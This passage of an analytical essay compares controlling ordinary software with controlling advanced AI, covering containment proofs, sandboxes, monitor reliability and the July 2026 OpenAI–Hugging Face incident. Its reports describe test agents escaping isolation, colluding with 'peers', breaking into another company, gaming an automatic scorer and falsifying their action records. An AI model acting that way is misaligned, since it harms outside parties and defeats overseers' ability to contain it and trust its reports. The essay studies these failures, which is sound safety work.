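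Attention to superintelligence may also distract people from ordinary computers. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Adam Elkus compares the fear of runaway machines with a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager who barely understands her old laptop and does not know that it is recording her through its camera and microphone. Elkus argues that computer security often serves people like her badly because it grew up around armies and large organisations. Solving Pearson's problem would help Jessica even if it taught us nothing about AI.

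The most serious doubt concerns Pearson's own design. He wrote in a forum discussion that a system for allocating resources among programs could align them "at least somewhat", but could not align a superintelligent malign program. Somebody would have to make sure that the computer didn't start with such a program on it, or find a completely different way of allocating resources. This is a large concession, because the ordinary problem begins with a bad program already on the machine.

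### How much easier is it?

One commenter suspected that nobody could completely solve the ordinary problem without making the computer generally intelligent. The converter and its honest twin give this some support. To tell them apart, a controller has to understand what their makers promised and work out what the owner would object to if she understood it. A controller that could do this for any program and any owner would need much of an educated person's knowledge of the world. Its owner would then have to keep the controller itself under control, so solving the ordinary problem would also require solving the harder problem of controlling advanced AI.

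Partial solutions avoid this difficulty. An operating system can cut off the converter's network access when the converter opens a document, without having to interpret the document, the converter's behavior or the owner's wishes. So the first step of the argument is sound for methods that restrict programs, but doubtful for methods that evaluate them.

Pearson also made his problem easier by tolerating minor misbehaviour that does not persist. Suppose a controller misses one harmful act in every 1,000, and programs on the machine attempt 1,000 harmful acts a year. The owner can expect about one miss a year, which is acceptable if she can repair the damage. If a single miss would be catastrophic, what matters is the chance of getting through the year without any:

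`(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37`

The same controller would then fail in almost two years out of three. To have a 99% chance of a year without failure, it could miss only about one act in 100,000. An experimenter who wanted to be 95% confident that the miss rate was that low would need about 300,000 trials without a miss.

This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If an opponent learned from each failure, the controller's record in earlier trials would be a poor guide to its future performance.

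Experiments on ordinary computers can show that a controller is inadequate for advanced AI, but they provide much weaker evidence that one is adequate. A controller that cannot stop the converter, which does not resist, probably won't stop something more capable. However, a controller that stops 1,000 simple programs may still fail against the first one that searches for a way around it.

*Making decisions in a real computer* argues that weighing every action separately is too slow, and Pearson thought this insight applied to both problems. He hoped that choosing between ways of making decisions would let him use fixed rules for some decisions, so that the system would not lie, murder or prevent people from switching it off.

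The point about speed does apply to any computer, but it was not new. Another commenter told Pearson that researchers already studied such choices under the name metareasoning. Pearson's proposal for making the rules last is also worrying. He suggested ensuring that they achieved the most utility, so a rule against lying might last only as long as honesty achieved more utility than lying.

### Can a weaker controller hold a stronger program?

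Pearson replied to the commenter who had questioned his two levels of decision-making. He said the commenter's reasoning was what separated the normal computer control problem from the AI control problem, because he thought it assumed that the controlled program was better at prediction than the controller.

That boundary is sensible. The converter predicts nothing, so even a simple controller can outdo it. A controller that decides how far to trust a superintelligence would have to anticipate a system that is, by definition, better at anticipation. Pearson admitted that the lower level was probably the better predictor in his own agoric design, so that design falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

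Some controllers, however, do not need to predict what a program will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send data over the network, no matter how clever its programs are. Similarly, a sandbox's designers must get the barrier right but do not need to know what the program inside will try.

A flaw in a sandbox matters only if something finds it, so more capable programs still need better sandboxes, which are harder to build. The converter will never look for flaws in the operating system unless its developers write code to do so. A program that can search for flaws on its own might escape a sandbox that had contained simpler programs for years.

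Elkus warns against taking this reasoning too far. Assuming that an opponent can anticipate every move and escape from any container means assuming that no defence can work. Real systems have particular abilities that people can test, so it is possible to investigate whether a given barrier would hold a given system.

### A proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof follows the same steps as Evans's argument about virus detection, with a harmful act in place of the infection.

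They write `R` for the program that a superintelligent machine runs and `D` for its input, which could be as complicated as the state of the world. A function `Harm(R, D)` would determine whether running `R` on `D` would harm people. A second function, `Control(R, D)`, would block the program if `Harm` returned "true" and let it run otherwise. A perfect `Harm` cannot exist, because applying it to the following program would reveal whether any given program `T` finishes on an input `I`.

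```
program HaltHarm(T, I)
  run T on I
  harm humans
end
```

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

Nothing in the proof depends on superintelligence. If the last step were "upload the contract", the proof would equally show that nobody can contain an ordinary laptop, at least if its memory were unlimited. This gives some support to the third step of Pearson's argument, because the two problems share this limit. It also makes the limit less alarming, since people have lived with it on ordinary computers for decades. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident of their safety for practical purposes, though they doubt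 that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

The theorem also depends heavily on its strict definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow every program that it has no reason to think harmful. As with virus detection, a designer can avoid the problem by blocking every program that the controller cannot show to be safe, though this gives up part of Pearson's requirement that good behaviour continue.

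A monitor could also let `HaltHarm` run and block only the harmful step, as it could with a virus. This works because the proof treats harm as a single, labelled operation. Blocking one step is less useful outside the proof, because a real AI might cause harm through a series of steps that each looks harmless, or by giving advice that someone follows.

Engineers also choose which programs they build, and the theorem doesn't stop them from proving mathematically that a particular one is safe, as with the operating system seL4. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann report in their 2017 paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, that seL4 also withstood a full-scale simulated attack that no other software had withstood. They add that its security still rests on some assumptions that are not strictly true, such as that the mathematical model of the hardware is accurate.

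Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They point out that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, like those that schedule trains. People would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a program restricted enough to verify could not do that.

This is a good answer for the superintelligence itself, but engineers could verify only its enclosure. They would then know which routes out of the enclosure existed, but not whether the AI's answers were safe to act on. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no, which reduces the risk that it will manipulate people but makes it much less useful. Lampson faced the same trade-off when he considered limiting how much data a channel could carry.

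Busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before finishing, illustrate the difficulty. About 40 programs with only five internal states had defeated every attempt to prove that they would run forever, until an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state cases in 2024. This shows that people can make progress on particular cases when no general method exists. It does not weaken the theorem, because each further state makes the task far harder.

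Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might bring the rate of mistakes arbitrarily close to zero. That would be as good as a solution for the owner of the home computer. But for a superintelligence, the earlier calculation still applies, as does the question of whether anyone could measure such a low rate before relying on it.

### When the program chooses the steps

Pearson assumes that programs have no agency. This fits the converter well, because if someone blocks the upload, only its developers can find another route. They would have to release an update, which might take days.

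The commenter who had raised the hammer control problem saw a limit to this. He observed that classical engineering control works by specifying precise actions and correcting every deviation from them. He argued that an "agenty" tool is meant to find its own way to an outcome without anyone specifying the steps. A controller then has no list of correct steps to compare with what the tool does.

Some malware now has a little of this flexibility because it calls an AI model while it runs. LAMEHUG, which appeared in Ukraine in 2025, sends written requests to a language model and runs the commands it returns, so a defender will not find those commands by searching the program's file. But the requests are fixed, and people wrote them to collect information from victims' computers, so people still chose the goal and the model only filled in some of the steps.

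AI agents can choose many more of their own steps than ordinary software can, and some have taken steps that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents in the tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed".

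| | The converter | LAMEHUG | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the overall goal? | Its developers | Its operators | OpenAI, which set the test |
| Who chose the harmful steps? | Its developers | A language model, at its operators' request | The agents |
| Who finds another route after a block? | Its developers | Mostly its operators | The agents |

The last row matters most for Pearson's assumption. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July and restarted the tests. Within days, agents were again communicating with each other and reaching the internet without OpenAI's authorisation.

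*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

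Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Some agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

OpenAI says a main cause of the incident was that the agents tried to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could mislead it. On either account, the agents broke into another company to pass a test.

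People disagree about whether the agents wanted anything. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects talk of autonomy or intent and says it conveniently lets the company avoid responsibility. Pearson's assumption can fail whoever is right. The ordinary problem was easier because a blocked program does not look for another way, and these programs looked for one.

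### Good programs as a check on bad ones

Pearson also assumed a mixture of good and bad programs, so the good ones might help restrain the bad ones. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had a similar hope for advanced AI. They preferred many AIs that served different people and kept each other in check, much as institutions do, so that no single system could dominate. Bostrom and others had concentrated on giving a single powerful AI the right goal.

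The July incident offers some evidence on this. According to OpenAI, some agents refused to take part, others argued against particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the main attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but cited helping their "peers" as a reason to continue.

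This is discouraging, but it does not refute Peterson and colleagues. The agents had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the same scorer. They also came from very few models, and CyberScoop reports that two models carried out the attack. A fault in one copy of a model is probably in all the others, whereas the programs on a home computer come from many unrelated makers. A fairer test would use agents that have different developers and competing interests.

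### Security failure or alignment failure?

People disagree about whether this was an ordinary failure of computer security or a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. On the security view, a company ran dangerous software behind inadequate barriers. The answer affects how much people can learn about AI from Pearson's problem. If better sandboxes and monitoring are enough, methods from ordinary computers carry over fairly directly.

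Vivek Haldar takes the first view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, subtitled "A Systems Problem More Than an Alignment Problem". Khlaaf blames OpenAI for neglecting very basic engineering practices that she says could have prevented the incident completely. A Tech Policy Press article also argues that the main lesson is not about alignment, and emphasises that companies must cooperate to secure agents across the internet. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that OpenAI's report made him wonder how the company's sandbox worked and who designed it.

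Plenty of evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in May. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to CyberScoop, but the run continued until a service failed a week later. Knight Capital failed in a similar way when it left 97 emails unread.

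OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting, but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It bases this on its own retrospective test, run after it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result may make the monitors look better than they are.

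Others emphasize the models more. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that companies had run such tests for years and that the models' capability was what had changed. His point explains why practices that had seemed adequate no longer were, though it doesn't show that the models were misaligned.

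OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) therefore sets out measures both to harden the company's research systems and to improve its models' alignment. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He used it for accidents that arise from the way parts of a complicated system interact, even when no single part fails dramatically.

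The two views conflict less than they seem to. A sound barrier would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whatever they tried, and agents that stopped at the limits of their task would have done no damage even behind a poor barrier. One of OpenAI's findings also fits both views. When it ran the model in the software that surrounds ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's standing instructions, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. The company therefore changed what the model attempted without retraining it.

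The security view seems more useful for preventing the next incident, because companies already know how to isolate programs and respond to alerts. But it doesn't fully explain this one, because security engineers normally assume that attacks come from outside, and here the company's own software attacked while working on an assigned test. A purely defensive response would also leave OpenAI relying on every barrier to hold against programs that keep looking for gaps.

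The evidence also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and studied about a week in detail. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The Decoder reports that METR called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs produced such behaviour, which METR says could take weeks or months.

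### What rewards taught the agents

OpenAI's account of the training is directly relevant to Pearson's plan to train a computer. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the company found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files, was becoming more common. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to cheat in the later tests.

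The home computer's owner makes the same mistake when she pays the converter for a good PDF. OpenAI's remedy resembles the one for the converter. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess both whether and how a model completed a task, and that reward the model for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

Better information helps only if the trained system cannot tamper with it. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all minor. When the agents reasoned about this, they considered the automatic scorer, not human investigators. But an automatic controller of the kind Pearson wanted would, like the scorer, have to judge programs from records of what they did.

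This is good evidence for the third step of Pearson's argument, because in both cases training on visible results can strengthen misbehaviour that the trainer doesn't see. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because AI researchers didn't need to study ordinary computers to learn this. They had seen it in their own experiments. OpenAI recalls a well-known example from about ten years ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the race.

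In 2017, Pearson could reasonably present ordinary computers as a way to run experiments that nobody could run on a superintelligence. Researchers can now experiment on AI agents that find their own ways to reach a goal. These agents resemble the systems that worry researchers far more closely than the converter does, so the ordinary problem has lost much of its advantage as a stand-in. It remains useful for studying barriers, since AI agents run on the same operating systems and networks as other programs.

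### Making computers harder to take over

Pearson gave another reason for the work, which does not depend on any similarity between controlling ordinary computers and controlling a superintelligence. He suggested that if many computers had good control systems, it would be harder for malicious actors to seize them and for a hostile AI to take over the internet.

Peterson and colleagues argued for a similar conclusion in more detail the same year. They expected that even if the first artificial general intelligence were perfectly enclosed, knowledge of how to build one would spread quickly, and some people would release theirs. Those AIs could find weaknesses in other computers and attack them. Only the rules that other systems enforced would limit them, and those rules would be no more reliable than the operating systems underneath. A world safe from such an AI would therefore already have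 to be safe from ordinary cyberattacks.

They also predicted that attackers would build software that could find unknown flaws while in contact with its target, probably before general intelligence arrived. OpenAI's account of July 2026 describes agents doing roughly that. The company expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so confining its own models will not protect everyone else.

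On this argument, secure computers are necessary but not sufficient. An AI could also rent computers, persuade people to give it access, or receive access from an owner who trusted it too much. In the last case, a control system that did what the owner wanted would not help. An automatic controller would also be a valuable target, because anything that can stop or restrict programs on millions of machines could do great damage if an attacker took it over. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused this kind of damage by accident.

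The larger obstacle is getting people to adopt secure systems. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, since the 1960s and 1970s, but a software industry worth trillions of dollars rests on foundations that nobody can make secure. A small company has little reason to do better, because attackers prefer larger targets. By the time it is large enough to be a target, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing them.

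They suggested introducing secure systems alongside the old ones, much as personal computers developed alongside mainframes before replacing them. They compared this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it. Several projects were attempting something similar in 2017, but they had little funding and none had spread widely.

Peterson and colleagues did not expect a disaster to change this. They thought a major breach would lead people to put more effort into familiar methods, because better ones would look too experimental in an emergency. OpenAI's response to the July incident only partly fits that prediction. It has announced stricter isolation, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. These are all familiar methods, but the first two follow the principle of least privilege. The measures also cover only OpenAI's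 research systems, while Pearson's claim depends on wide deployment. A hostile AI that could not get into OpenAI's computers would still find millions of others on which any program can open whatever its user can.
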